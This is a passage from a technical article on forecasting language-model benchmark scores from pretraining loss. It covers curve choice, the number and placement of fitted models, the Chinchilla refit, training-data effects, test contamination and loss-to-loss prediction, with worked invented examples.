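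*EdgeBench* gives a different argument for the logistic curve. It models a task as a network of parts, in which solving one part makes others easier to solve. In the simplest case, every solved part helps every unsolved part equally. Progress is then slow at first because few parts are solved, fastest halfway through, and slow again when few remain. If x is the proportion solved, its rate of growth with respect to the logarithm of working time is proportional to x(1 − x), which gives a logistic curve. Nothing guarantees that x also follows a logistic curve as pretraining loss falls.

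These arguments are most useful for rejecting some curves or giving others more weight. They rarely determine a curve's constants. Even someone convinced that the curve is logistic has to estimate its midpoint, steepness and ceiling from data on the available models.

### Averaging over several curves

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises most existing methods for giving only a single best estimate, although extrapolation is inherently uncertain. One way to include uncertainty about the curve is to give each candidate a weight and combine their forecasts. The total variance then has two parts:

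total variance = average variance within each curve + variance between the curves' forecasts

Suppose each of the three forecasts in the example has a standard error of 3 percentage points at a loss of 2.1. The logistic curve alone gives a 95% interval from 54% to 66%. Weighting all three curves equally gives an average forecast of 66%, a standard deviation of about 15 points, and a 95% interval from 48% to 92%. Almost all the extra width comes from differences between the curves' forecasts. Testing the four models on more questions might reduce the 3-point errors but would barely narrow the combined interval.

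The weights are also subjective. Equal weights are simple, but the bound at 100% is a good reason to give the exponential less. Even if the exponential gets only 10% and the line and the logistic curve get 45% each, the interval still extends to 89%. A forecaster could instead set the weights by how well each curve fits the existing models. If the measured scores typically vary by 1 percentage point, the four results favour the logistic curve over the exponential by odds of only about 2.5 to 1. The straight line would lose nearly all its weight because it fits the two weakest models badly, though its supporters would reply that they never meant it to apply to those models.

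Averaging also can't account for curves nobody included. If there is a sharp break between 2.4 and 2.1, all three forecasts could be wrong in the same direction. The average can be misleading too, since none of the three curves predicts 66%. Someone using the forecast will usually learn more from the three separate predictions and their weights.

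## How many data points are needed, and where

Two analyses of benchmark scores, published a year apart, reached different conclusions about whether progress on individual tasks is predictable. They used similar benchmarks but very different numbers of models.

*Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 blog post, tested whether tasks that had improved quickly from one model to the next would keep improving quickly. It used Google's published scores for PaLM at three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Across tasks, the gain from the first size to the second explained only about 4% of the variation in the gain from the second to the third. The correlation was also close to zero for DeepMind's Gopher models, which had up to 280 billion parameters, and for the step from Gopher to Chinchilla.

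In 2023, Epoch AI used 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, covering five orders of magnitude of training compute, which gave tens of data points per task. Its researchers estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, then fitted an S-curve relating loss to score. They backtested this method by fitting the curve to only the weaker models and checking its predictions for the stronger ones. The error was below 10% for over half of the individual tasks, but much larger for some others. For a benchmark's overall score, the average error was 6 percentage points when predicting across a tenfold increase in compute.

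### Why the two designs disagree

The post's method uses the middle model twice. If that model happens to do well on a task, the first gain looks too big and the second too small. Noise therefore pushes the correlation down, while real differences between fast and slow tasks push it up. Suppose that each task improves by the same amount at both steps, that this amount varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, and that every score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ. Then

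correlation = (τ² − σ²) / (τ² + 2σ²)

which is zero when τ and σ are equal. Many of the subjects in MMLU have only around 100 questions, so for a model that gets about half of them right, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the true gains also vary by 5 points between subjects, the correlation vanishes, even though some subjects really do improve faster than others. With ten times as many questions, the same subjects would give a correlation of 0.75.

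The author argued that noise alone would make the correlation negative, and the formula does give −0.5 when τ is zero. One commenter replied that a correlation near zero therefore implies enough signal to offset the noise. The author thought it unlikely that the two would cancel in every comparison. S-curves can also weaken correlations, because a task that has just improved quickly may be about to level off, and one that has stayed flat may be about to improve quickly. Two gains aren't enough to show where a task is on its curve, though a long series of models often is.

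Another commenter objected to treating tasks as data points. Comparing one pair of models on 62 tasks gives only one comparison between models. Retraining a model with a different random seed could change its scores on many tasks at once, and adding tasks wouldn't show by how much.

The two analyses also measured different things. The post tested whether a task's rate of improvement persists, and Epoch AI tested how close a predicted score came to the real one. A forecaster can predict that a task at 85% will end up near 90% without knowing whether it will improve faster than other tasks. Epoch AI's result is more relevant to forecasting scores, but it applies only once scores have begun to rise. Epoch AI found it difficult to predict steep increases from poorly performing models alone.

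### The error of a straight-line forecast

For a straight line, a forecaster can calculate exactly how the number and position of the fitted models affect the forecast. Lourie and colleagues set out the algebra for scaling laws in 2026, and it works equally well for a line from loss to score. Let x measure how far a model's loss has fallen and y its score. When least squares fits the line, the forecast at a new x is a weighted sum of the existing scores, and the weight on model i is

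hᵢ = 1/n + (x − mean)(xᵢ − mean) / Sxx

Here n is the number of models, the mean is that of their x values, and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from it. If each score has independent noise with standard deviation s, the variance of the forecast is s² times the sum of the squared weights. The cross terms in that sum cancel, because the distances from the mean add up to zero. This leaves

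variance = s² · [1/n + (x − mean)² / Sxx]

With five models at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the target at 1.5, half a range beyond the last model, the mean position is 0.5 and Sxx is 0.625. The forecast's variance is therefore s² × (0.2 + 1.6), and its standard error is 1.34s. The forecast weights the five scores by −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, so a one-point error in the strongest model's score moves it by one point, five times as much as the same error in the middle model's score.

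The table compares this design with three others. The last column applies each design, without noise, to the logistic curve from the previous section's invented example. The fitted losses in that example run from 3.0 to 2.4, so the target loss of 2.1 is also half the fitted range beyond the last model. The true score at the target loss is 60%.

| Fitted models | Standard error from noise | Straight line's forecast (true score 60%) |
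|---|---|---|
| Five, evenly spaced | 1.34s | 42% |
| Twenty, evenly spaced over the same range | 0.77s | 40% |
| Five, with only the strongest moved halfway to the target | 1.08s | 49% |
| Five, evenly spaced up to that halfway point | 0.99s | 49% |

Adding fifteen models nearly halves the standard error but makes the forecast slightly worse. The standard error formula accounts only for noise. If the true relationship is curved, adding models in the same range only makes the estimate of the wrong line more precise. Moving the strongest model closer to the target reduces the forecast error from 18 points to 11, because the fit then includes more of the curve.

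Moving it takes a lot of compute, however. Suppose the original five runs span a factor of 1,000 in compute, and each tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same amount. The four designs then use 1.2, 3.3, 5.8 and 6.4 times the compute of the largest original run. If noise were the only problem, the twenty runs would be more precise than either design with a stronger model and would use less compute. Whether a stronger model is worth the extra compute depends on how much the forecaster doubts the curve.

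If noise were the only concern, it would also be better to cluster the models at the ends of the range. In the original range, two models at the bottom and three at the top give a standard error of 0.94s. But with no models in between, a forecaster can't check whether the scores there follow a straight line.

The standard errors in the table are for the line. A future model's score will also deviate from the line, so the standard error for predicting that score is higher, at 1.67s instead of 1.34s. Forecasters also have to estimate s from how far the scores lie from the line. With five models and two constants, they have only three degrees of freedom for this estimate, so a 95% interval for the line has to extend 3.18 standard errors each way. With twenty models, it has to extend only 2.10.

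### One expensive model among six

The successful forecast by Gadre and colleagues used five models to forecast loss, and the same five plus a larger one to forecast task error. The losses below come from the formula they fitted to models trained on RedPajama, a public text dataset.

| Parameters | Training tokens per parameter | Approximate loss | Used to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 20 | 5.4 | Loss and task error |
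| 11 million | 320 | 4.6 | Loss and task error |
| 79 million | 20 | 3.9 | Loss and task error |
| 154 million | 20 | 3.6 | Loss and task error |
| 411 million | 20 | 3.2 | Loss and task error |
| 1.4 billion | 20 | 2.8 | Task error only |
| 6.9 billion | 20 | 2.5 | Neither (target) |

Including the 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the total compute about elevenfold. Without it, the error in the forecast for the 17-task average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%, or about 5 percentage points. For RefinedWeb, another collection of web text, the error rose from 2.94% to 15.79%, but for C4 it rose only from 0.14% to 0.42%. Including the model cut the gap in loss between the fitted range and the target from about 0.7 to 0.3. The extra model did not help with every task. For models trained on C4, leaving it out cut the forecast error for ARC-Easy from 29% to 1% but raised the error for OpenBook QA, a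 set of science questions, from 17% to 96%.

Gadre and colleagues also fitted forecasts to many other sets of their models. Forecasts of task error generally needed more compute than forecasts of loss to reach the same accuracy. We would expect this if loss follows a regular trend even among tiny models, while their task scores are mostly near chance.

Five and six are misleadingly small numbers, though, because the researchers first trained 435 models to find good settings for the small ones. They kept only the best models for their compute, dropped one group that did better than the general trend, and chose four configurations that followed the trend closely. They also note that their default set predicts well compared with other sets that use similar amounts of compute. Someone who trained five or six models without this preparation should expect larger errors.

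The second 11-million-parameter model is trained on 320 tokens per parameter because, if every model had 20, parameters and data would always grow together and the fit couldn't separate their effects on the loss. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) shows that how well a fit can separate the constants depends on the formula and on where the runs lie. Less noise makes each constant more precise but doesn't make up for a poor choice of runs. The paper recommends spreading runs about equally over several ratios of tokens to parameters. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026) chooses runs one at a time, according to how much each should improve the prediction for the target. It reports good extrapolations at a small fraction of the usual cost.

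### Checkpoints as extra points

A developer can get more data points by training a ladder of small models, but using saved checkpoints takes much less compute. Loss falls through many values during a training run, and each checkpoint provides a loss and a score.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, trained 12 models with 43 million to 3 billion parameters. On most of their benchmarks, only three of the finished models did clearly better than chance. They therefore saved 30 evenly spaced checkpoints from each run and kept those that had a lower training loss than before and scored at least 5 points above chance. A straight line fitted from loss to score on these checkpoints predicted the results of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 5% and a 13-billion-parameter model to within 10%, on six benchmarks. A curve fitted directly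 from compute to score was less accurate.

Checkpoints from one run aren't independent, because they share a random seed, an architecture and an order of training data. If the model is unusually bad at a task, most of its checkpoints probably are too. For estimating an average, m checkpoints from one run are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With 30 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. An analysis that treats 90 checkpoints from three runs as 90 models will therefore give much too narrow an interval. The rule for keeping checkpoints can also bias the line. Near the cut-off, checkpoints with lucky scores survive and unlucky ones don't, so the weak end of the line is too high and its slope too shallow.

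Using checkpoints is easier to justify when predicting scores from loss than when predicting the loss itself. Losses from partway through a learning-rate schedule are misleadingly high, as in Kaplan and colleagues' work, but this doesn't bias the step from loss to score if models with equal loss have equal abilities. Chen and colleagues accordingly used only finished models to predict loss. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, also uses only the last checkpoint of each model by default in its own experiments.

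But Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, found that checkpoints improve forecasts of loss too. They gathered losses from 485 published models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. Fits that included checkpoints predicted the loss of the largest model in a family considerably better than fits that used only the end of training. Checkpoints from the start of training were an exception. For some families, such as OPT and Pythia, leaving out those from the first 10 billion tokens reduced the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

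Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" for predicting loss and say they can be small. Their fits also used checkpoints from those models. They found that a single anomalous model could spoil a fit, and that including a larger model sometimes made the prediction worse. Different random seeds can change the loss by up to about 4%, so they prefer training several models of different sizes to training one big one. A 4% error is small for comparing training methods, but at a loss of 2.1 it would change the invented logistic forecast by about 8 percentage points.

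### Public models from many families

Another inexpensive option is to use models that others have already trained. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected 77 models from 21 families. A family usually has only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable curve of its own, so they looked for a way to put all the models on one curve.

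Loss was no use for this, because the families differ in their tokenizers and training data. Instead, Ruan and colleagues took each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks and looked for a few underlying abilities that would account for them. One general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three explained about 97%. Within a family, ability rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

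ability = θ · log(compute) + ν

The constants θ and ν differ between families. A tenfold increase in compute raised general ability by 0.52 for Llama 2 but only 0.13 for OPT. The same logistic curve then converts ability into a score on a harder task for all the families. The researchers used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent. They suggest that 10 to 20 well-chosen models would be enough for most studies of this kind.

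The method gives many more points in the steep part of a curve than any one model family can. But the 77 models aren't independent points, since models in the same family share data and design. Some families were trained mostly on code or synthetic text and may have unusual strengths that three underlying abilities don't capture.

The shared curve also leaves part of the forecasting problem unsolved. The researchers could place GPT-4 on the ability scale because its scores on the simpler benchmarks were already known. For a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster has to predict its ability from its family's line, which is again fitted to only three to five points. The close fits within families (R² above 0.9) are only mildly reassuring, because any three scores that rise in order, at evenly spaced amounts of compute, have an R² of at least 0.75.

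### A loss floor that moved

Even hundreds of runs may not determine every constant. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the original Chinchilla runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01, and refit the scaling law. Their refit moved the loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03 on the new estimate.

The original researchers confirmed that the difference arose because the program searching for the best constants had stopped too early. It averaged the misfit over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made the remaining improvements look negligible. The same mistake affected the confidence intervals, which came from refitting the formula to random resamples of the runs. Each refit stopped near its starting values, so the results were misleadingly similar.

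The suspiciously narrow intervals were for the exponents that specify how model size and training data should grow with compute. The interval for model size ran from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues' own 80% interval was about 50 times as wide, and they calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would require around 600,000 training runs.

Their own standard error for the floor, 0.03, accounts for the variation expected from a different random sample of similar runs, but not for a different decision about which runs to include in the fit. They had left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, whose losses were unusually high. Including them raised the floor to 1.89, a change of more than two standard errors.

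Comparing the two formulas shows how they can agree on the data and differ beyond it. With the unrounded constants, they give:

| Model | Original formula | Refitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla's compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |

At the last of these losses, the invented logistic curve gives scores of 83% and 78%. Other conclusions are less sensitive to the change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the practical advice on dividing compute between parameters and data.

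Even with a reliable search program, a forecast can be ambiguous because different constants may fit the data almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal fit and can also find how far the predictions of other nearly optimal fits diverge. In one artificial dataset, two sets of constants both had a misfit within 1% of the lowest possible. When both were extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

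They also tested four real datasets, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. For each, they looked for alternative fits at least as close as the standard method's. At 300 times the largest run, the most extreme alternatives differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss. These factors show how far apart close fits can be, but not how likely each value is. Lourie and colleagues saw similar variation from sampling alone when they estimated several scaling laws from separate samples of 128 runs on their small models. The laws agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely.

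### Two, three and four free constants

Fitting a curve requires at least one data point per constant. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) adds that a law for both model size and data needs at least two measurements along each, and that errors measured before models leave the initial plateau provide little information about the rate of improvement. With exactly as many points as constants, a curve can usually pass through every point, so the forecaster cannot estimate the noise or notice a poor fit.

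Each additional constant makes extrapolation much less certain. A quadratic and a cubic are convenient stand-ins for curves with three and four constants, because their errors are easy to calculate. For a target half a range beyond the last of several evenly spaced models, the standard errors are:

| Free constants | Five models | Twenty models | Models needed for 1.34s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (straight line) | 1.34s | 0.77s | 5 |
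| Three (quadratic) | 3.97s | 2.59s | 87 |
| Four (cubic) | 13.9s | 9.0s | about 1,200 |

S-curves can be even harder to extrapolate when all the models are weak. In the invented example, where no fitted model scores above 31%, five evenly spaced models give a standard error of about 2.5s for a logistic curve with two constants. Fitting the ceiling as well raises the standard error to about 17s. If the typical scatter, s, is one percentage point, that is an error of about 17 points, which would make the second forecast almost worthless.

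If a curve has two fitted constants and there is good reason to trust it, five independent models that score clearly above chance are a defensible minimum for a forecast half a range ahead. With three constants, ten models give the same precision only about 15% of a range ahead. With four, even twenty models give it only about 8% of a range ahead, and if the ceiling is one of the constants, some of the models should score close to it. The counts of five, ten and twenty are a judgement, chosen to leave spare points for estimating the noise. A backtest needs at least one more model, stronger than all the fitted ones.

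Gadre and colleagues' forecast is consistent with these limits. They fitted three constants to six models, and their target lay beyond the strongest model by only about 13% of the range the models covered. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, that distance would have been about 32% of the range, and the forecast made without it was much less accurate for two of the three training datasets.

Few forecasters have twenty comparable models. METR's analysis of OpenAI's losses had 13. With so few models, forecasters can often do better by fixing some constants in advance. The score from guessing is usually known, a check of the answer key can suggest a ceiling, and constants from other model families may help too. Choshen and colleagues found that the five constants of the loss formula tend to vary together, so that three combinations account for over 99% of the differences between families.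 Using constants for model size from earlier work, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter one. The same method was off by 15% to 37% for the largest OPT model, so forecasts that borrow constants need to allow for error in them.

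## How training data and test text shift the curve

Constants fitted to one family of models can be wrong for another, partly because the families were trained on different text. They can also be wrong for a later model in the same family, since developers often change the mixture of training text between models. A forecast for a future model therefore includes an assumption about its training data, even if the forecaster never states it.

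### What better data can do

Token quality is how much a training token improves performance on the tasks of interest, compared with an average token. The term covers three different effects:

- Better data can lower the loss that a model reaches with a given amount of compute.
- Data closer to the tasks can raise scores at the same loss.
- Benchmark questions in the training data can raise scores without improving the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.

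In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and colleagues (2025) added a data-quality parameter to the Chinchilla formula to describe how better data lower the loss. They added different amounts of noise to the training data and found that loss changed predictably with quality. If each curated token were worth two ordinary ones, training Chinchilla on curated text would shrink the formula's data term from 0.163 to 0.134, lowering the loss by about 0.03. Getting the same improvement with ordinary text would take twice as many tokens and twice the compute.

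A forecaster who predicts loss from compute with the old constants will therefore expect too high a loss and too low a score. Measuring the new model's loss corrects this, but only if it is measured on the same text as before, because some text is easier to predict. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) estimated a loss floor of 2.17 for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, and 0.85 for StarCoder, a collection of computer code. A developer who added code to the training data could see the training loss fall even if the model got no better at anything.

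*Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, an earlier paper from 2024, used a quality-adjusted token count to directly predict accuracy on eight reasoning tasks. This approach can't show whether better data helped by lowering the loss or by resembling the tasks more closely, since both raise accuracy.

The second effect is clearest when two models have the same loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. Some had trained on C4, some on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for their educational value), and some on a version of the Pile, a mixture that includes books, papers and code. The researchers measured each model's average loss on five collections of general text, and its loss on the right answers to five multiple-choice benchmarks. These are the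 results for Mamba, a design that differs considerably from the transformers used in most language models:

| Training data | Loss on general text | Loss on right answers | MMLU answers only | HellaSwag answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 | 3.23 |

The C4 and FineWeb-Edu models predict general text almost equally well, but the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on right answers is 0.87 lower, so it typically gives each token of a right answer about 2.4 times the probability. Two-thirds of the gap comes from the exam questions in MMLU. On HellaSwag, which covers everyday scenes, the C4 model is slightly better. The Pile model has the lowest loss on general text but predicts right answers hardly better than the C4 model. A curve fitted to C4 models would therefore underestimate FineWeb-Edu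 models on MMLU and slightly overestimate them on HellaSwag.

The gap is large compared with the gains from scale. A smaller C4 model had a loss 0.09 higher on general text and 0.22 higher on right answers. At that rate, a C4 model would have to lower its general loss by roughly 0.35 to match the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on right answers. The same rough calculation for the transformers in the study gives nearly 0.5. The gap in accuracy could be smaller or larger.

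Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaked test questions in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with solutions. The fitted loss floor on the test set was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316 copies. A single copy brought almost every model's loss below the floor for clean text, so the scaling law, taken literally, implies that one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited compute on clean text would.

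It took many more copies to change scores than to change loss. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies, then jumped to the maximum at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions instead of learning mathematics. The 100 copies were a large share of the training tokens, about 2% for the biggest model and a fifth for the smallest. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect.

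When test questions leak into training data, the resulting bias depends on which models saw them. If only the new model did, its reported score will exceed a forecast fitted to models that had not seen them, even if the forecast was right about its ability. If the older models saw them too, the curve is too high and will overestimate how well a future model does on new questions. Leaked validation text causes another error, because it lowers the measured loss and so raises the score the curve predicts.

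### A web-text curve applied to curated text

In an invented example, a forecaster has fitted the logistic curve from the earlier sections to models trained on ordinary web text. The curve has its midpoint at a loss of 2.2 and a steepness of 4. The next model should reach a loss of 2.10, so the forecast is 60%.

The developer then uses the same compute to train a model on curated text. The model's loss on the original web validation text is 2.05. Because the curated text is more similar to the benchmark, the midpoint of the curve moves from 2.2 to 2.35. A tenth of the benchmark's questions are also in the curated text, and the model has memorised their answers.

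| What the calculation includes | Loss | Midpoint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only (the forecast) | 2.10 | 2.20 | 60% |
| Lower loss | 2.05 | 2.20 | 65% |
| Lower loss and closer data | 2.05 | 2.35 | 77% |
| Lower loss, closer data and leaked questions | 2.05 | 2.35 | 79% |

The forecast is 19 percentage points below the reported score. Measuring the new model's loss would remove only about 5 points of this error. Another 12 points come from the shift in the midpoint, which cannot be detected from the loss. The last 2 points come from memorised answers, so a fair test would compare the forecast with 77%, the score without them.

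A midpoint shift of 0.15 is small compared with the 0.35 to 0.5 estimated for the small models above. With a shift of 0.35, the model would score 88% even without the leaked questions. The forecast can also be too high. If the developer had chosen text less relevant to the benchmark, and the midpoint had moved to 2.05, the model would score 50%, which is 10 points below the forecast even though the loss was better than expected.

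### The text on which loss is measured

A forecaster who plots models trained on different data on one graph has to measure their losses on the same text. In their 2025 review, Lourie and colleagues showed that the choice of text can determine which training data look better. They used models that Gadre and colleagues trained on C4 or RedPajama, and measured loss on either C4 or code in 100 programming languages.

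| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both sets of models follow the same curve | C4 models look much better |
| CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage | RedPajama models look better | C4 models look better |

This is probably because RedPajama includes code, while C4 has very little. Suppose two models, one trained on each dataset, both score 50% on HellaSwag and have a loss of 3.0 on C4. On code, the RedPajama model might have a loss of 1.5 and the C4 model 2.2. A RedPajama model weak enough to have a loss of 2.2 on code would score well below 50%. On the graph for code, C4 therefore seems to produce better results at the same loss, although the two original models have the same HellaSwag score.

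A developer who only wants to choose between two datasets can avoid the problem by comparing scores at equal compute, but a forecaster who starts from loss can't. OpenAI measured the losses behind Pachocki's forecast on its own code, so a larger share of code in the training data could lower them without improving, say, medical knowledge as much. Averaging the loss over several kinds of text makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but the forecaster still has to choose the texts and their weights.

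### The same task in two experiments

Two research groups can get different trends even with the same training data and validation text. Lourie and colleagues compared models from Gadre and colleagues with another group's models on ten tasks, measuring every model's loss on C4.

Three of the ten still showed clearly different trends. Two were Commonsense QA and BoolQ, discussed earlier. The third was MMLU, where scores rose in both sets of results, but the curves had different shapes and very different amounts of scatter.

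The groups used different model designs and prompts. One varied the number of worked examples by task, while the other always gave five hand-picked ones. Some tasks had different numbers of answer options, which changes the score a model would get by guessing. The groups also differed in whether the model had to choose among listed options or the program compared the probabilities the model gave to the answers themselves. This difference matters most for weak models, which may give the right answer the highest probability before they have learned the multiple-choice format. Because all of these changed together, we can't tell from the comparison how much each one mattered.

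Faulty software can shift a curve as well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used evaluation program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. They worked with its developers to correct the error in August 2025. A forecaster who combined scores from before and after the correction could mistake its effect for progress by the models. Rerunning the older models with the corrected program avoids this, if they are still available.

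### Predicting one loss from another

If new data move the curve, a forecaster needs to know how far. Brandfonbrener and colleagues looked for a formula that converts one loss into another. They trained 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets, which ranged from web pages to mathematics and code. The losses followed what they call a shifted power law:

L₁ = E₁ + K · (L₀ − E₀)^κ

L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, E₀ and E₁ are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. The formula relates how far each loss is above its floor, and the relation is a straight line if κ is 1.

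The formula can compare two models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens from different datasets. Between FineWeb-Edu and StarCoder, K was 0.63 and κ was 1.10, with floors of 1.97 and 0.85. If a model trained on FineWeb-Edu is 0.5 above its floor, the matching model trained on StarCoder should have a loss on code of

0.85 + 0.63 × 0.5^1.10 ≈ 1.14

The formula can also relate a single model's training loss to its loss on the right answers of a benchmark. For models trained on FineWeb-Edu, κ was 1.08 on HellaSwag, so the two losses fell almost in proportion. On ARC-Easy, κ was only 0.36, so equal drops in training loss produced larger drops in benchmark loss as the training loss approached its floor. Reducing the training loss from 1.0 to 0.5 above its floor lowers the loss on ARC-Easy answers by 1.03, and reducing it by a further 0.25 lowers the ARC-Easy loss by another 0.81.

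Brandfonbrener and colleagues then tested the method on models with 3.3 billion parameters, trained with 20 times the compute of the largest run used in the fit. In the main test, a developer has already trained a large model and several small ones on FineWeb-Edu, plus eight small models on a new dataset. The task is to predict the loss on right answers for a large model trained on the new dataset. The table gives the average errors as percentages of the actual loss.

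| Benchmark | From FineWeb-Edu training loss | From FineWeb-Edu answer loss | From compute, using only the new dataset | Assuming the data make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 11.5% |

Ignoring the change in data produces large errors, as the last column shows. Starting from the training loss reduces the error substantially, but a simple curve from compute does almost as well on HellaSwag and slightly better on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Starting from the answer loss can be worse than assuming no difference, probably because scatter then affects both sides of the formula. Even the best result for ARC-Easy leaves a sizeable error. At a loss of 3, an error of 10% is 0.3, which changes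 the probability of each token by a factor of about 1.35.

The method was more accurate at predicting loss on the new training data itself. The converted scaling law, which used only eight models from the new dataset, explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation in loss among all 88, while a law fitted to those eight alone explained 45% to 97.5%. The researchers suspect that poor estimates of the floors cause most of the method's failures, and they expect the same problem beyond the twentyfold range they tested.

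They also plotted accuracy against training loss and got a different curve for each of the six training datasets, but the models all fell roughly on one curve when accuracy was plotted against loss on the right answers. Changing the data therefore seems to affect accuracy mainly by changing how well a model predicts the right answers. They couldn't find a reliable formula for the shared curve, partly because accuracy also depends on the model's predictions for the wrong answers.

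### Equal loss when the data stay fixed

Mayilvahanan and colleagues extended this work to more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one part of the training at a time. Changing the training data greatly shifted the curve relating general loss to answer loss. Changing the tokenizer or architecture had little effect, and model size, context length and the optimiser settings they tried had almost none.

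In six pairs of Mamba and transformer models, each pair trained on the same data, the losses on right answers differed by at most 0.18 within a pair. Changing the data alone had shifted this loss by up to 0.87. Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. A few published models did not fall on the curve for their data, possibly because they used the same parameters to encode input tokens and to predict output tokens.

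The perplexity-capability correspondence is the assumption that models with equal loss have similar abilities if the training data stay fixed. Lourie and colleagues (2026) checked it on small transformers with two different architectures, and the results for both followed the same trend. The trend can be noisy, and on some tasks it isn't monotonic. So the correspondence lets a developer compare two designs by their loss, but it doesn't predict what a model with a lower loss than any yet trained will be able to do.

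A developer comparing designs can keep the data fixed, but someone forecasting models several years ahead has no reason to expect that.

Some changes to the training data may not shift the curve. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several strategies for expanding a limited supply of training data, across a range of model sizes. All the runs fell on one curve relating validation loss to average accuracy on five benchmarks. Expanding a dataset probably has less effect on what a model learns than replacing it with text about other subjects.

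Even when the training data is fixed, pretraining loss doesn't always predict task performance. The optimiser in *Nexus* (2026) gave nearly the same pretraining loss as standard ones but better results on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, models with a lower pretraining loss usually did better, but in three of the five groups some did worse. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had seen no effect from weight decay, but they tried only two values and didn't fine-tune the models.

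Overfitting can also make loss a poor guide to ability. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), validation loss began to rise for some conventional language models while their benchmark scores kept improving, so a forecaster who relied on validation loss would have predicted falling scores. Loss on right answers can rise without harming accuracy if loss on wrong answers rises faster, and the gap between the two kept widening in these models.

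### Giving some tokens more weight

Ordinary loss counts every token equally, although some say much more about a particular ability. In a worked solution, predicting the result of a calculation requires arithmetic, while predicting the next "the" mostly requires grammar. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, proposed a weighted loss that emphasises the tokens most relevant to each benchmark:

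C = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ

score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + exp(−α(C − β)))

Here n is the number of characters in the text, which makes models with different tokenizers comparable, and wᵢ is the weight of token i. The score from guessing is γ, while α and β control the slope and midpoint of a logistic curve. To find the weights, the researchers repeat three steps:

1. A small language model reads the validation text, and a new final layer assigns a weight to each token.
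2. They calculate the weighted loss for existing models and fit α and β to those models' benchmark scores.
3. They adjust the new layer to reduce the remaining errors.

The validation text consisted of 550 examples drawn from the benchmarks' own validation sets. Ge and colleagues fitted the weights to smaller models from several open families, then predicted the scores of larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Taking the square root of their mean squared errors gives these typical errors, in percentage points:

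| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Ordinary loss | Loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| CMMLU, another set of Chinese exam questions | 5.8 | 16.4 | 19.2 |

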